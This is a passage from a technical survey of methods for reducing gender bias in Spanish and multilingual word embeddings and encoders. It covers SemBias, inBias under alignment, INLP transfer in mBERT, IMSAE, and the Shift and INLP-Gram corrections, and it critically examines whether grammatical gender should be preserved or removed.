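| Gender-preserving autoencoder | 72.9 | 15.9 | 11.2 |
| Counterfactual, basic | 78.9 | 3.8 | 17.2 |
| Counterfactual, linear | 69.3 | 9.1 | 21.6 |
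| Counterfactual, kernel | 80.4 | 6.7 | 12.9 |

These SemBias scores are the best evidence for translated lists. Three of the four older methods improved the Spanish vectors a little, and the kernel variant improved them a good deal. Some of the methods even worked better in Spanish than in genderless Korean, where the conceptor and the two autoencoders lowered the score from 80.4 per cent to between 55.9 and 61.3. However, a fall in stereotyped answers is not enough to show that the vectors have improved. The linear variant roughly halved the share of such answers, but the program then chose unrelated pairs more often and correct pairs slightly less often.

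SemBias does not measure the effect on agreement. The first step of the counterfactual method trains the vectors for *hijo* and *hija* to differ only in the five gender numbers. If training succeeds, those five numbers must hold the information needed for agreement as well as semantic gender. The midpoint for a noun like *luna* would then lose its grammatical gender along with any association with women. Shin and colleagues tested quality only in English, where this loss cannot occur. The kernel variant lowered the English part-of-speech tagging score by just 0.12 per cent, but when 18 people rated analogies from the English vectors, the average rating for making sense fell from 0.875 to 0.744.

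Banerjee, Ereyi and Castro are more pessimistic. In *Double-Hard Debias*, a course project at Princeton University, they tried five methods on Spanish GloVe vectors and concluded that all of them work significantly worse than in English. They were mainly interested in Double-Hard Debias, which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2020. Because word frequency distorts the gender direction, this method removes a component related to frequency before running ordinary hard debiasing.

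Pessimism about transferring English methods rests mostly on Gonen and Goldberg's clustering test. For the 500 most male and 500 most female words, Double-Hard Debias lowered clustering accuracy from 100 to 74.2 per cent in English but only to 95.9 per cent in Spanish. Grammatical agreement alone could account for the Spanish clusters, so this comparison does not show that more bias survived in Spanish. On WEAT, the method worked at least as well in Spanish, where the effect size for career and family fell from 1.40 to 1.03, compared with 1.81 to 1.53 in English. The students also measured average projections onto a gender direction, but the Spanish average was only 0.006 before debiasing, so there was almost nothing to reduce.

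The materials were poor as well. Memory limits forced the students to cut the vocabularies, and they relied on machine translation with limited human correction. One list pairs *aviadora* (female aviator) with itself and *amante* (lover) with *maestro* (teacher), evidently from *mistress* and *master*. The students did measure quality in Spanish, and the share of analogies solved rose from 41.7 to 46.4 per cent after Double-Hard Debias. On the questions about meaning alone it rose from 30.8 to 53.7 per cent, a jump so large that the uncorrected vectors look like an unreliable baseline. With translation this careless, the project is weak evidence about how the methods work in Spanish.

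### Shared spaces of static vectors

A shared space offers a way round translated lists. Engineers usually train the vectors of each language separately and then align them, which means finding a linear map that carries one language's vectors to the positions of their translations in another. Zhao and colleagues asked what this does to gender bias. They collected 257 pairs of occupational nouns in each of their four languages and defined a measure called inBias:

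inBias = average over all pairs of | dist(masculine form, male words) − dist(feminine form, female words) |

Here dist is the average of 1 − cos between the noun and each of ten words such as *he* or *she*. If *doctor* is 0.60 from the Spanish male words and *doctora* is 0.68 from the female words, the pair contributes the difference, 0.08. This measure suits two-form nouns better than a projection does, because agreement moves *doctor* closer to *él* (he) and *doctora* closer to *ella* (she), and the two effects cancel out if they are equally strong.

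| Language | Not aligned | Aligned to English | Aligned to Spanish | Aligned to German | Aligned to French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.084 | – | 0.064 | 0.069 | 0.064 |
| Spanish | 0.080 | 0.089 | – | 0.063 | 0.064 |
| German | 0.108 | 0.112 | 0.071 | – | 0.080 |
| French | 0.097 | 0.111 | 0.080 | 0.080 | – |

Researchers usually align every language to English, but doing so made the Spanish vectors slightly more biased. Aligning them to German or French instead lowered the Spanish bias score to slightly below 0.066, the score after alignment to debiased English vectors. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend aligning to a language with grammatical gender.

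There is reason to doubt that explanation. A pure rotation leaves every cosine similarity unchanged, so it could not alter inBias. The alignment must also have stretched or squeezed the space, and inBias, unlike the effect size in WEAT, is not divided by the overall spread of the similarities. A map that squeezes all the similarities together would therefore lower the score without making the vectors fairer. The result for Turkish also casts doubt on the explanation. Turkish has neither grammatical gender nor separate words for *he* and *she*, yet aligning English to Turkish lowered the English score by 30 per cent, more than aligning it to any gendered language did. That alignment badly damaged the vectors, and only 53 per cent of words were translated correctly. For Spanish aligned to French, translation accuracy was 87 per cent, so damage on that scale does not explain the lower Spanish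 score.

Results from a practical task give the recommendation some independent support. Zhao and colleagues trained programs to predict people's occupations from short biographies, after removing names and pronouns, and compared accuracy for women and men. In Spanish, the average gap per occupation was 6.6 points with unaligned vectors, 7.1 after alignment to English, 5.5 after alignment to German and 4.3 after alignment to French. Overall accuracy fell by 1 to 2.5 points. In French, alignment to Spanish narrowed the gap from 11.6 to 11.2 points, but alignment to German widened it to 12.1.

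Lauscher, Glavaš and colleagues (2020), in *A General Framework for Implicit and Explicit Debiasing*, transfer a debiasing function from one language to another. They learn the function for the first language's vectors, map the second language's vectors into the same space and apply the function there. They report that this removed or weakened bias in languages without ready-made word lists, and that their functions did not degrade the semantic information in the original vectors.

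Preserving meaning does not guarantee preserving grammar, though. A function learned from English was trained without examples of gender agreement, so its effect on *enfermera* depends on where the alignment placed the word. A translation test would not reveal a loss of agreement, since *enfermero* and *enfermera* both translate as *nurse*. *Debiasing Multilingual Word Embeddings* (2021), which covers three Indian languages and English, reports less bias but slightly lower quality, both with separate vectors and with a shared space.

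### Multilingual encoders

Multilingual BERT (mBERT) and XLM-RoBERTa need no alignment step, because each is a single network trained on text in many languages at once. Their contextual embeddings offer the most direct test of whether English and Spanish share a gender component.

In *Analyzing Gender Representation in Multilingual Models*, Gonen, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022) tested mBERT on about 256,000 English, 43,000 French and 47,000 Spanish biographies. They averaged the model's vectors over each biography and trained a linear classifier to predict the person's gender. A classifier trained on English correctly predicted gender for 84.0 per cent of the Spanish biographies, almost as many as one trained on Spanish (86.0 per cent). Always guessing "male" would have been correct for 72.6 per cent.

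Removal did not transfer between languages, although this evidence looks like strong support for a shared component. The researchers ran 100 rounds of INLP in one language and applied the result to another. Spanish INLP reduced the accuracy of gender prediction in Spanish to 72.5 per cent, no better than guessing, while English INLP left it at 82.8 per cent.

The difference arises because the languages share only the two or three directions that carry most of the information about gender, which INLP finds first. Each language also has many weaker directions of its own. The first direction found in English had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the first found in French, the second pair had 0.60 and the third 0.45, but the average absolute similarity over all pairs of the 100 directions was 0.04. Spanish showed the same pattern. A classifier needs only one good shared direction, but removing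 gender requires finding every direction, because a new classifier can recover gender from those that remain.

Some of the private Spanish directions presumably encode grammatical agreement, since a biography of a woman contains many feminine adjectives and participles. If so, leaving them in place, as English INLP does, could help someone who wants to remove only stereotypes. But the experiment does not separate agreement from stereotypes, so the private directions may encode both. The only test of quality was predicting professions. English INLP hardly changed accuracy in Spanish (57.8 to 57.1 per cent), while Spanish INLP lowered it to 51.8 per cent. Gonen and colleagues attribute the larger loss to the link between gender and profession within a language.

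Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2023) report a more favourable result in *Investigating Bias in Multilingual Language Models*. They tested five debiasing methods on mBERT in English, French, German and Dutch, but not Spanish. Their test, CrowS-Pairs, consists of pairs of sentences that differ in a few words, one more stereotyped than the other. An unbiased model should prefer the more stereotyped sentence half the time. Before debiasing, mBERT preferred it in 60.9 per cent of the German pairs about gender. SentenceDebias, which extends hard debiasing to whole sentences, lowered this to 50.0 per cent when the team ran it on German text and nearly as far, to 51.7 per cent, when they ran it on English text.

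mBERT scored 50.8 per cent in French before debiasing, so there was nothing to correct. Two methods that retrain the model on English text raised the French score to about 60 per cent. Debiasing in French also gave the worst average results for English, French and German. Reusens and colleagues suspect that grammatical gender is partly responsible, though debiasing in French helped Dutch more than debiasing in any other language did.

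Each sample had only 40 sentence pairs and was drawn three times, so a change in one pair moves the average by 0.8 points. The main result, an average reduction of 13 per cent for SentenceDebias, covers race and religion as well as gender. The team did not measure whether the model still handled French or German well after debiasing.

The two studies are compatible. SentenceDebias removes a few leading directions, which languages share, and that can be enough to change which of two sentences a model scores higher. INLP is meant to remove all gender information that a linear classifier could detect, which also requires removing the directions specific to each language. A correction transferred from English can therefore improve a bias score while most of the information about gender remains.

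How much two languages share also depends on the model. *Bias Beyond English* (2025) found a large gap between English and other languages in XLM-RoBERTa, both in how severe the bias is and in how well their representations align. For text-generating models, *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs* (2024) advises caution about relying on transfer.

Shao and colleagues tried to overcome the problem of private directions by borrowing from several languages at once. Their method, IMSAE, starts with a matrix that records how each dimension of the model's vectors varies with gender:

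Ω = Σ x zᵀ

Here x is the vector of one text, z is its gender label, and the sum runs over all the texts in a chosen group of languages. A standard decomposition of Ω finds the direction most strongly linked to gender, and a projection removes it. With two genders, one pass yields only one direction, so the method repeats the step for every possible group of source languages, such as English alone, German alone, and the two together. Each pass starts from the vectors produced by the earlier projections. Each group gives a slightly different direction, and the hope is that together they cover the gender directions of a language that has no data.

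The team measured how much more often a program correctly predicted people's professions from their biographies for one gender than for the other. They took vectors from mBERT and two larger language models. The table compares a correction that used only the target language with IMSAE using only other languages.

| Model | Target language | Gap before (points) | Own language only | Other languages only |
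|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | French | 22.8 | 19.4 | 22.2 |
| mBERT | German | 27.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | French | 25.0 | 19.3 | 24.5 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | German | 26.8 | 21.6 | 27.2 |
| Mistral 7B | French | 23.1 | 18.2 | 21.3 |
| Mistral 7B | German | 23.3 | 23.3 | 22.5 |

French data narrowed the French gap by 3.4 to 5.7 points, while data from other languages narrowed it by only 0.5 to 1.8. In German, data from other languages narrowed the gap more than German data did in two of the three models, but the largest reduction it achieved was 1.9 points. Task accuracy changed by at most half a point.

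Spanish appears in a second experiment, which used mBERT to detect hate speech in tweets. The demographic labels describe the person who wrote each tweet. Without any Spanish data, IMSAE reduced the Spanish gap between racial groups from 10.2 to 1.0 points and the gap between age groups from 12.9 to 4.9, but the gap between men and women grew from 3.6 to 5.9. The gender gap also grew in Italian and Polish, which have grammatical gender, while in English it fell from 4.4 to 0.1. Shao and colleagues conclude that grammatical gender can be a structural barrier to transfer.

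Portuguese does not fit this account. It also has grammatical gender, but its gender gap fell from 12.0 to 6.8 points while the gaps for race and age grew. The Portuguese training set had only about 800 tweets and the Spanish one about 1,900, so chance may explain part of the pattern in both. Accuracy in Spanish stayed at 63.7 per cent, but a program can detect hate speech without knowing whether an adjective agrees with its noun, so that figure is not evidence that debiasing preserved information about agreement.

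## The view that grammatical gender should be kept and only the bias removed

A program that translates *the good nurse* into Spanish needs the noun's gender to choose between *buena* and *buen*, while a program that detects hate speech doesn't need it. This is a reason to keep grammatical gender and remove only the stereotypes when the vectors will be used to translate or generate text.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as bias. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender*, the workshop version of their study, Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2019) argue that a feminine noun's closeness to words for women is not a bias, since the noun's grammatical form may be enough to cause that closeness. They also reject McCurdy and Serbetçi's proposal to lemmatise the training text, because this would lose too much information.

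Acting on this view requires telling the two kinds of gender apart inside the vectors. In the full version of their study, Zhou and colleagues describe a way to do this, with a new definition of bias and several corrections based on it.

### Two gender directions

Zhou and colleagues used fastText vectors trained on the Spanish Wikipedia. They first computed a gender direction much as Bolukbasi's team had in English, by applying principal component analysis to the differences between the vectors for pairs such as *mujer* and *hombre*. One component stood out in Spanish and French, as in English. This direction, d_PCA, mixes semantic gender with grammatical agreement.

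To estimate the agreement part they needed a second direction, and word pairs could not supply it, because *mesa* (table) has no masculine partner. They therefore collected about 3,000 masculine and 3,000 feminine common nouns and applied linear discriminant analysis (LDA). This procedure takes two labelled groups of vectors and looks for the line on which the groups lie far apart compared with the spread inside each group. The solution points along

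S⁻¹ (μ_m − μ_f)

where μ_m and μ_f are the average masculine and feminine vectors and S records how the nouns vary within each group. Without S⁻¹, the formula gives the line between the two averages, which is what Zhou and colleagues used in the workshop version. The extra factor reduces the weight of directions in which nouns differ a great deal for reasons unrelated to gender. It is not always an improvement: in contextual embeddings, Xiao and Li found that the simple difference of averages works better than LDA.

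The resulting grammatical gender direction, d_g, predicted the gender of held-out nouns with an accuracy of 0.92 in Spanish and 0.83 in French, so a single direction captures most of the distinction between masculine and feminine nouns.

Zhou and colleagues then subtract the overlap between the two directions, the cosine of 0.389:

d_s = d_PCA − ⟨d_PCA, d_g⟩ d_g

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, written with a dot in the earlier formulas. The result, d_s, is at right angles to d_g and serves as the semantic gender direction.

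The invented example of *luna* from the discussion of hard debiasing shows what the subtraction achieves. There, *luna* was at (0, −0.4), and removing the mixed direction, about (0.92, 0.39), gave the word a male lean. With d_g at (0, 1), the new formula gives

d_s = (0.92, 0.39) − 0.39 × (0, 1) = (0.92, 0)

or (1, 0) after rescaling to length 1. The projection of *luna* onto this direction is zero, so there is nothing to remove and the word stays where it was.

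In the real vectors, too, most nouns for things lay near zero on the semantic axis, while masculine and feminine nouns fell on opposite sides of the grammatical one. In the workshop version of their paper, Zhou and colleagues mention two exceptions, *flor* (flower) and *perfume*, which both fell on the female side of the semantic axis. *Flor* is feminine, so leftover agreement might explain its position. *Perfume* is masculine, so agreement would have moved it toward the male side. If we place *perfume* at an invented (−0.2, 0.4), removing its component along d_s moves it to (0, 0.4). This achieves the approach's goal of removing the word's association with women while keeping its masculine grammatical gender.

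The subtraction, however, changes the direction only modestly. With an overlap of 0.389, d_s still has a cosine of 0.92 with the original d_PCA. Any agreement that lies outside the single line d_g remains in d_s, and the correction will treat it as meaning. The subtraction can also remove semantic gender from d_s. Zhou and colleagues' examples of masculine and feminine nouns include *woman* as well as *water* and *table*, and if the list contains many nouns for people, d_g will include some semantic gender.

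### Bias as asymmetry between two forms

For a noun that names a thing, the goal is a semantic projection of zero. Zero would be the wrong goal for a two-form noun such as *enfermera*, so Zhou and colleagues ask whether its two forms are equally far out. Using the WEAT association score s, with male words as A and female words as B, they define the bias of a two-form noun as

b = | |s(w_m, A, B)| − |s(w_f, A, B)| |

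Here w_m is the masculine form and w_f the feminine one. If *doctor* scored 0.10 and *doctora* −0.16, the bias would be 0.06. For nouns that name things, the bias is the absolute value of s.

Zhou and colleagues plotted Spanish occupation words along the grammatical and semantic gender directions, and the masculine and feminine forms fell on opposite sides of zero on both. The two forms were about equally far from zero on the grammatical direction, but the feminine forms were farther out on the semantic direction. A few words fell outside their group, including *él* (he) and *científica* (female scientist), and the researchers suspect that these words are too common or too rare to have typical vectors.

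If the masculine form has a positive score and the feminine form a negative one, b equals |s(w_m) + s(w_f)|, which is twice the distance from zero to the midpoint between the forms. At the midpoint, the two forms' opposite effects on the score cancel, leaving the position of the profession as a whole. The measure is therefore a reasonable Spanish counterpart to the projection of the English word *nurse*.

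There is some evidence that the score picks up stereotypes. Zhou and colleagues compared occupations' scores in Spanish and English, keeping the sign to show which gender each occupation leaned toward, and found a rank correlation of 0.45 (p = 0.0004). *Nurse* and *mathematician* each leaned toward the same gender in both languages, while *chef* leaned in opposite directions.

But stereotypes may not explain all of the asymmetry. Because the masculine is the default form, *enfermero* also appears in text about mixed groups, while writers hardly ever use *enfermera* for a man. Even in a text with no stereotypes, we would expect the masculine form to be more weakly associated with words for men than the feminine form is with words for women. One can regard the default masculine as a bias in its own right, as the definition in effect does, but it is different from the belief that nurses are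 women, and b combines the two in one number.

### Shifting the two forms

The first correction, Shift, removes the component along d_s from nouns for things. It moves the masculine and feminine forms of an occupation along d_s until they are equally far from an anchor point, which is zero in the simplest version.

Suppose the projections onto d_s are +0.10 for *enfermero* and −0.30 for *enfermera*, with male positive. Their midpoint is −0.10, so both forms have to move by +0.10:

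- *enfermero*: +0.10 + 0.10 = +0.20
- *enfermera*: −0.30 + 0.10 = −0.20

The program adds the same vector to both words, so the difference *enfermero* − *enfermera* is unchanged in every dimension and the distance between them stays at 0.40. This preserves more than the equalising step of 2016, which deletes every difference between the two words except gender. Because d_s is at right angles to d_g, neither form moves along the grammatical direction, so a program that uses that direction to identify the noun's gender can still choose *la* or *el*.

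A drawback of this shift is that it makes *enfermera* less female only by making *enfermero* more male. The scores in the workshop version of Zhou and colleagues follow this pattern closely. The masculine occupations' association with male words doubled from 0.463 to 0.925, while the feminine occupations' association with female words fell from 1.334 to 0.873. Both changed by about 0.46, so the total was almost unchanged.

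Moving only *enfermera*, to −0.10, could also produce equality, and it would weaken the overall link between the profession and gender. The better choice depends on the use. A stronger male component does no harm if *enfermero* always means a man, but if a program processes *enfermeros* in a job advertisement addressed to everyone, the shifted vector ties the advertisement to men more strongly than the original did.

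### Using English as an anchor

Zhou and colleagues also found two problems in spaces that hold both Spanish and English vectors. *Nurse* lay closer to *enfermera* than to *enfermero*, as the English stereotype would predict. Applying hard debiasing to the English words first removed this bias, but the English words then lay closer to the masculine Spanish forms in general.

For this setting they define the semantic direction with gender pairs from both languages and the grammatical direction with Spanish nouns only. They then compare several corrections:

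- De-Align applies hard debiasing to the English vectors and aligns the Spanish vectors with the result. *Enfermero* and *enfermera* both translate as *nurse*, so a *nurse* without a female lean should end up more nearly between them.
- Shift with an English anchor makes the two forms equally far from the English word instead of from zero. If *nurse* projects to −0.05, the forms in the example move to +0.15 and −0.25, each 0.20 away from it.
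- The hybrid method applies De-Align and then Shift, with either zero or the corrected English word as the anchor.

De-Align can do little to reduce bias within the Spanish vectors themselves. If the alignment only rotates the space, every cosine similarity between two Spanish words stays the same, including those between *enfermera* and the words for women. In the workshop version, the association scores before and after De-Align are identical to four decimal places. De-Align does change the position of the English words relative to the Spanish ones, which matters for translation.

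### Results in Spanish

The main test covers 58 Spanish occupations. It adds up the association scores of the masculine and feminine forms separately, then takes the difference between the sizes of the two sums. To measure the quality of the embeddings, Zhou and colleagues used a word similarity test from 2017 and a translation test with 1,500 words to translate and 200,000 candidate answers.

They also devised a test of gender agreement. It takes the English vector for *doctor*, subtracts *good*, adds the feminine *buena*, and ranks all Spanish words by their closeness to the result. The right answer is *doctora*, or *doctor* if the masculine *bueno* is added instead. Seven adjectives and 58 occupations give 406 combinations. The score is the mean reciprocal rank, in which the correct word counts 1 if it ranks first, 1/2 if second, and so on.

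| Measure (Spanish) | Original | Shift, zero anchor | Shift, English anchor | De-Align | Hybrid, zero anchor | Hybrid, English anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetry score | 3.69 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 3.57 | 0.31 | 2.25 |
| p-value | 0.000 | 0.113 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.733 | 0.002 |
| Word similarity | 0.739 | 0.736 | 0.736 | 0.739 | 0.736 | 0.736 |
| English to Spanish, first answer correct (%) | 79.2 | 80.7 | 80.7 | 76.5 | 80.7 | 80.7 |
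| Retrieval of feminine forms | 0.207 | 0.251 | 0.251 | 0.292 | 0.345 | 0.315 |
| Retrieval of masculine forms | 0.694 | 0.677 | 0.677 | 0.678 | 0.640 | 0.670 |
| Retrieval gap | 0.487 | 0.426 | 0.426 | 0.386 | 0.295 | 0.355 |

Shift removes over 90% of the asymmetry and barely lowers word similarity. De-Align has little effect on the asymmetry, as expected from the geometry, but narrows the retrieval gap more than Shift does. The two corrections act on different things, so it makes sense to combine them, and the hybrid with a zero anchor narrows the gap by slightly more than the sum of their separate effects. The results are similar in French, where the hybrid lowered the asymmetry score from 2.34 to 0.24 and the retrieval gap from 0.489 to 0.327, while word similarity fell from 0.729 to 0.722.

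The retrieval gap is the most informative of these figures, because it comes from a task in which the program has to find a noun of the right gender. With the original vectors, the score for women was 0.207, about what it would be if the feminine form always came fifth. The hybrid correction raised it to 0.345, about what it would be if the form always came third. That is a real gain, but more than a quarter of the narrowing came from worse results for men, whose score fell from 0.694 to 0.640. Masculine forms were still far easier to retrieve after the correction.

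The steep fall in the asymmetry score is weaker evidence than it appears, because the correction moves words until nearly the same quantity is zero, and the test uses the same occupations that the correction moved. The method does not affect occupations outside its list of pairs or stereotypes attached to adjectives.

Summing over occupations can also hide stereotypes about particular professions, because biases in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose the masculine and feminine forms of *nurse* score +0.10 and −0.30, and those of *engineer* score +0.30 and −0.10. Each pair has a bias of 0.20, but in opposite directions. The masculine forms add up to 0.40 and the feminine forms to −0.40, so the score for the two professions together is zero. The summed score therefore mainly detects a bias in the same direction across most occupations, such as the one the default masculine would produce.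 Shift does correct each pair separately, but the drop in the summed score from 3.69 to 0.31 is weak evidence that stereotypes about particular professions were a large part of what it removed.

Zhou and colleagues prefer the hybrid with a zero anchor because it reduces the bias to a statistically insignificant level, and they call the other methods' effect on the p-value marginal. The p-values are too weak a basis for that preference. Shift with a zero anchor has the same asymmetry score as the hybrid, 0.309, and its p-value of 0.113 is also above the usual limit of 0.05. Shift with an English anchor scores only slightly higher, at 0.332, yet has a p-value of 0.001. A p-value depends on how widely the individual words vary as well as on the size of the gap. With 58 occupations, or 23 in French, a real difference can easily fail to reach significance, so a high p-value does not show that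 the bias has gone, and the case for the hybrid depends on the retrieval test.

The hybrid's translation scores are hard to explain. It starts with the De-Align vectors, whose scores differ from those of the original vectors both from English to Spanish and from Spanish to English. Yet the hybrid scores 80.7 per cent from English to Spanish and 79.2 per cent from Spanish to English, exactly the same as Shift alone. For the scores to match, moving some of the nouns along one direction in the vector space would have to cancel every effect of De-Align on translation. The same coincidence appears in French, and Zhou and colleagues don't comment on it. I would therefore treat the 80.7 per cent as evidence about Shift, which improved on the original by about 22 words in 1,500, and leave open what the hybrid does to translation.

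No test directly measures whether grammatical gender survived, though the retrieval test comes closest. A more direct test would classify nouns as masculine or feminine before and after the correction, but Zhou and colleagues report no such comparison. The geometry gives good reason to expect little change along d_g, but the original classifier's accuracy of 0.92 implies that some grammatical information lies outside it.

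The larger doubt is about the bias that remains. In the workshop version, Zhou and colleagues answered Gonen and Goldberg's criticism of projection methods by arguing that shifting words along the semantic direction does reduce bias in a gendered language. In the full version, they concede that the approach "might not entirely remove the gender bias." This caution is well founded, because Shift changes only one coordinate out of 300, and Gonen and colleagues found in their Italian experiment that a change of that kind hardly altered the similarities between words.

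### Hindi and Marathi

Hindi and Marathi are partly comparable to Spanish, since both have grammatical gender and two forms for many professions. In *Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Hindi and Marathi*, Kirtane and Anand (2022) compiled 166 professions in each language, divided them into neutral and gendered, and had five native speakers check the lists. They then compared two ways of reducing bias in fastText vectors. Full projection removes the gender component from every word's vector, while partial projection is supposed to keep some of it for words such as *king* and *queen*.

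For professions with two forms, their main measure is again a kind of symmetry. They rank the masculine forms by closeness to the average male word and the feminine forms by closeness to the average female word, then correlate the two rankings. A value of 100 per cent means that the professions are in the same order in both rankings. The table gives two figures wherever Kirtane and Anand computed the gender direction in two ways.

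| Language | Before (%) | Full projection (%) | Partial projection (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 69.0 | 71.4 and 85.7 | 90.4 and 88.0 |
| Marathi | 42.5 | 21.5 and 23.8 | 64.2 and 76.2 |

In Marathi, removing all gender by full projection halved the correlation. Kirtane and Anand suggest that this damaged words that are male or female by definition, which would support keeping gender. In Hindi, however, full projection raised the correlation, so the Marathi result does not hold in general.

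The success of partial projection is also difficult to credit to the gender it is meant to preserve. Its formula is

w' = w − (w · v) v + μ

where v is the gender direction and μ is the average of the male and female words that define it. After this operation every word has the same component along v, namely μ · v. *King* and *queen* are no easier to tell apart on that direction than they were after full projection. Adding one vector to every word also makes all words more alike, which may raise the correlation without removing a stereotype. For neutral professions, the corresponding score reached 99.7 per cent in both languages, a suspiciously perfect result. Kirtane and Anand did not test the corrected vectors on any practical task, so their results add little to the case for preserving gender.

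### INLP-Gram

A stronger correction has to address the many gender directions that Shift leaves unchanged. In English, Ravfogel and colleagues found that gender spans dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions, many of which INLP removes. To test its effect, they grouped strongly male-leaning and female-leaning words into two clusters and measured how well the clusters matched the words' lean. INLP reduced the score from 100 per cent, a perfect match, to 0.31 per cent. Hard debiasing had left this clustering largely in place.

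If INLP were applied unchanged to Spanish, it would remove much of the grammatical gender information along with the stereotypes. If the labels came from a word's position between *él* and *ella*, as they did from *he* and *she* in English, the male-leaning words would be mostly masculine and the female-leaning ones mostly feminine. A classifier could then predict the labels from grammatical gender alone, and each round of INLP would remove more of that information. A clustering score near zero would then be a warning sign, since grammatical gender alone should keep masculine and feminine words somewhat apart.

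In *Preserving Grammatical Gender when Debiasing Word Embeddings in Spanish*, Morote Martínez, Consuegra-Ayala and Lloret (2025) present INLP-Gram, which adapts INLP to reduce gender bias in Spanish vectors while preserving information about grammatical gender. They evaluated it with WEAT and a grammatical gender classification test, and they report that it reduces the bias effectively and maintains the grammatical distinctions.

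Combining the tests improves on the 2019 work. In Spanish, a lower WEAT score is ambiguous by itself, because debiasing may have weakened the association between a noun and the words for women by removing either a stereotype or grammatical agreement. If a classifier can still sort nouns into masculine and feminine afterwards, wholesale loss of grammatical gender is no longer a plausible explanation.

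But WEAT is a weak test of whether INLP has removed bias. The English vectors of Ravfogel and colleagues passed it even though a neural network could still recover the original gender bias of most words. INLP-Gram could likewise do well on WEAT and leave similar bias in the vectors. Success in classifying nouns shows that the vectors still contain information about grammatical gender, but not that a translation program would use it to write *la buena enfermera*.

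Researchers have begun to pursue the same aim in full language models. *Dual Debiasing* (Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil, 2025) presents a method that reduces stereotypes while preserving factual gender, including in translation. In both word embeddings and language models, the more directions a method protects for the sake of grammatical agreement, the more of the stereotype it may leave behind. The vector for *enfermera* (female nurse), for example, reflects the word's feminine grammar, its female meaning and the stereotype of nursing as a female profession.

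## The view that grammatical gender should be removed too

The Spanish word *mesa* (table) is feminine, but a table is neither male nor female. Keeping the gender of such words makes every correction harder, because a method that preserves grammatical agreement may also preserve some of the bias. Some researchers would therefore remove grammatical gender from the vectors too. They think the gender of a noun for a thing is arbitrary, and that leaving it in the vectors distorts the similarities between words and can keep tests from detecting stereotypes.

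### Is the gender of a thing part of its meaning?

The gender of a thing's name is largely arbitrary, as the Spanish and German words for the sun and the moon showed. *Grammatical Gender, Neo-Whorfianism, and Word Embeddings* (Kann, 2019) lists 18 everyday objects, 17 of which have names with opposite genders in the two languages.

Speakers might still come to think of a thing as feminine because its name is grammatically feminine. The psychologist Lera Boroditsky and her colleagues asked German and Spanish speakers to describe objects in English. For a key, which is masculine in German but feminine in Spanish (*llave*), the German speakers chose adjectives like *heavy* and *jagged*, while the Spanish speakers chose adjectives like *elegant*. If speakers generally think this way, the female lean of *llave* is part of what the word means to them, and removing it loses some of that meaning.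 But Kann reports that Anne Mickan and colleagues twice failed to replicate the result.

Evidence from large bodies of text at first seemed to support Boroditsky. *On the Relationships Between the Grammatical Genders of Inanimate Nouns* (2020) found a statistically significant link between the gender of inanimate nouns and the adjectives people use with them. In *The Causal Influence of Grammatical Gender on Distributional Semantics* (2023), Stańczak, Du and colleagues asked whether gender causes that link. A noun's meaning could influence both its gender and its adjectives, which would produce the link even if gender had no effect on the adjectives.

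The team built a statistical model with all three elements and fitted it to Wikipedia text. In Spanish, knowing a noun's gender reduced the uncertainty about its adjectives by 0.24 bits. The researchers then calculated which adjectives people would use if they could set the gender of every noun to g and leave its meaning alone:

p(a | do(G = g)) = Σ p(a | g, n) p(n)

Here a is an adjective, n is the meaning of a noun, and the sum runs over all the nouns. Gender reduced the uncertainty by only 0.00005 bits, and the results for German, Hebrew, Polish and Portuguese were similar. The remaining effect was statistically distinguishable from that of randomly shuffled genders, but it was far too small to matter in practice. The study covers only common nouns and has to use word vectors or a lexical database as a stand-in for meaning, though both led to the same conclusion.

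For practical purposes, gender adds nothing to the meaning of an inanimate noun, though meaning does have some influence on gender. *Quantifying the Semantic Core of Gender Systems* (2019) compared the genders of inanimate nouns in 18 languages with word vectors from languages without grammatical gender, such as English and Turkish, and found a correlation. Removing everything that helps predict a noun's gender may therefore remove a little of its meaning too.

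The distortion that gender causes is much larger. Gonen and colleagues took pairs of Italian nouns that people had rated as very similar and looked up each noun's position in the other's list of nearest neighbours. The average position was 4,884 for pairs with the same gender and 12,947 for pairs with different genders. In English, the translations of the different-gender pairs were closer, with an average position of 2,467, against 6,978 for the same-gender pairs. Gender also affects the output of newer systems. *Beyond Content* (2025) tested text-to-image programs in five languages with grammatical gender and found that masculine words in a prompt tended to produce more pictures of men and feminine words more pictures of women, with some exceptions.

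### Lemmatising the whole text

The most direct way to keep grammatical gender out of the vectors is to remove it from the training text. Lemmatisation turns *la llave bonita* (the pretty key) into *el llave bonito*, so *llave* no longer has feminine words around it.

McCurdy and Serbetçi tested this on subtitles in English, Dutch, German and Spanish. They used 5,700 documents available in all four languages, so differences between languages could not come from subject matter. For each language they trained ten sets of word2vec vectors on the original text and ten on a lemmatised copy, and averaged the results. They then ran WEAT twice, first comparing career and family words, and then comparing masculine and feminine nouns for objects, such as the words for the sun and the moon, to see whether the masculine nouns were closer to words for men.

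| Language | Career and family: statistic | Effect size | p | Object nouns: statistic | Effect size | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.61 | 1.6 | < 0.01 | – | – | – |
| Dutch | 0.18 | 1.0 | 0.03 | – | – | – |
| German | 1.53 | 0.85 | 0.08 | 2.62 | 1.9 | < 0.01 |
| Spanish | 0.13 | 1.0 | > 0.3 | 2.38 | 1.9 | < 0.001 |

In Spanish, the grammatical association was clearly stronger than the stereotyped one, with an effect size of 1.9, close to the maximum of 2, compared with 1.0. The WEAT statistic was 18 times as large for the grammatical association, but that ratio exaggerates the difference because the statistic is a sum over words and grows with the length of the lists and the spread of the vectors. For example, the German career statistic is nearly 12 times the Spanish one, although the German effect size is smaller.

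Grammatical gender also affected whether the stereotype showed up. McCurdy and Serbetçi drew up lists with five masculine and five feminine nouns for each topic. The difference between career and family words was 0.01 among the masculine Spanish nouns and 0.19 among the feminine ones. Someone who tested only masculine nouns would have concluded that the Spanish vectors contained no such stereotype.

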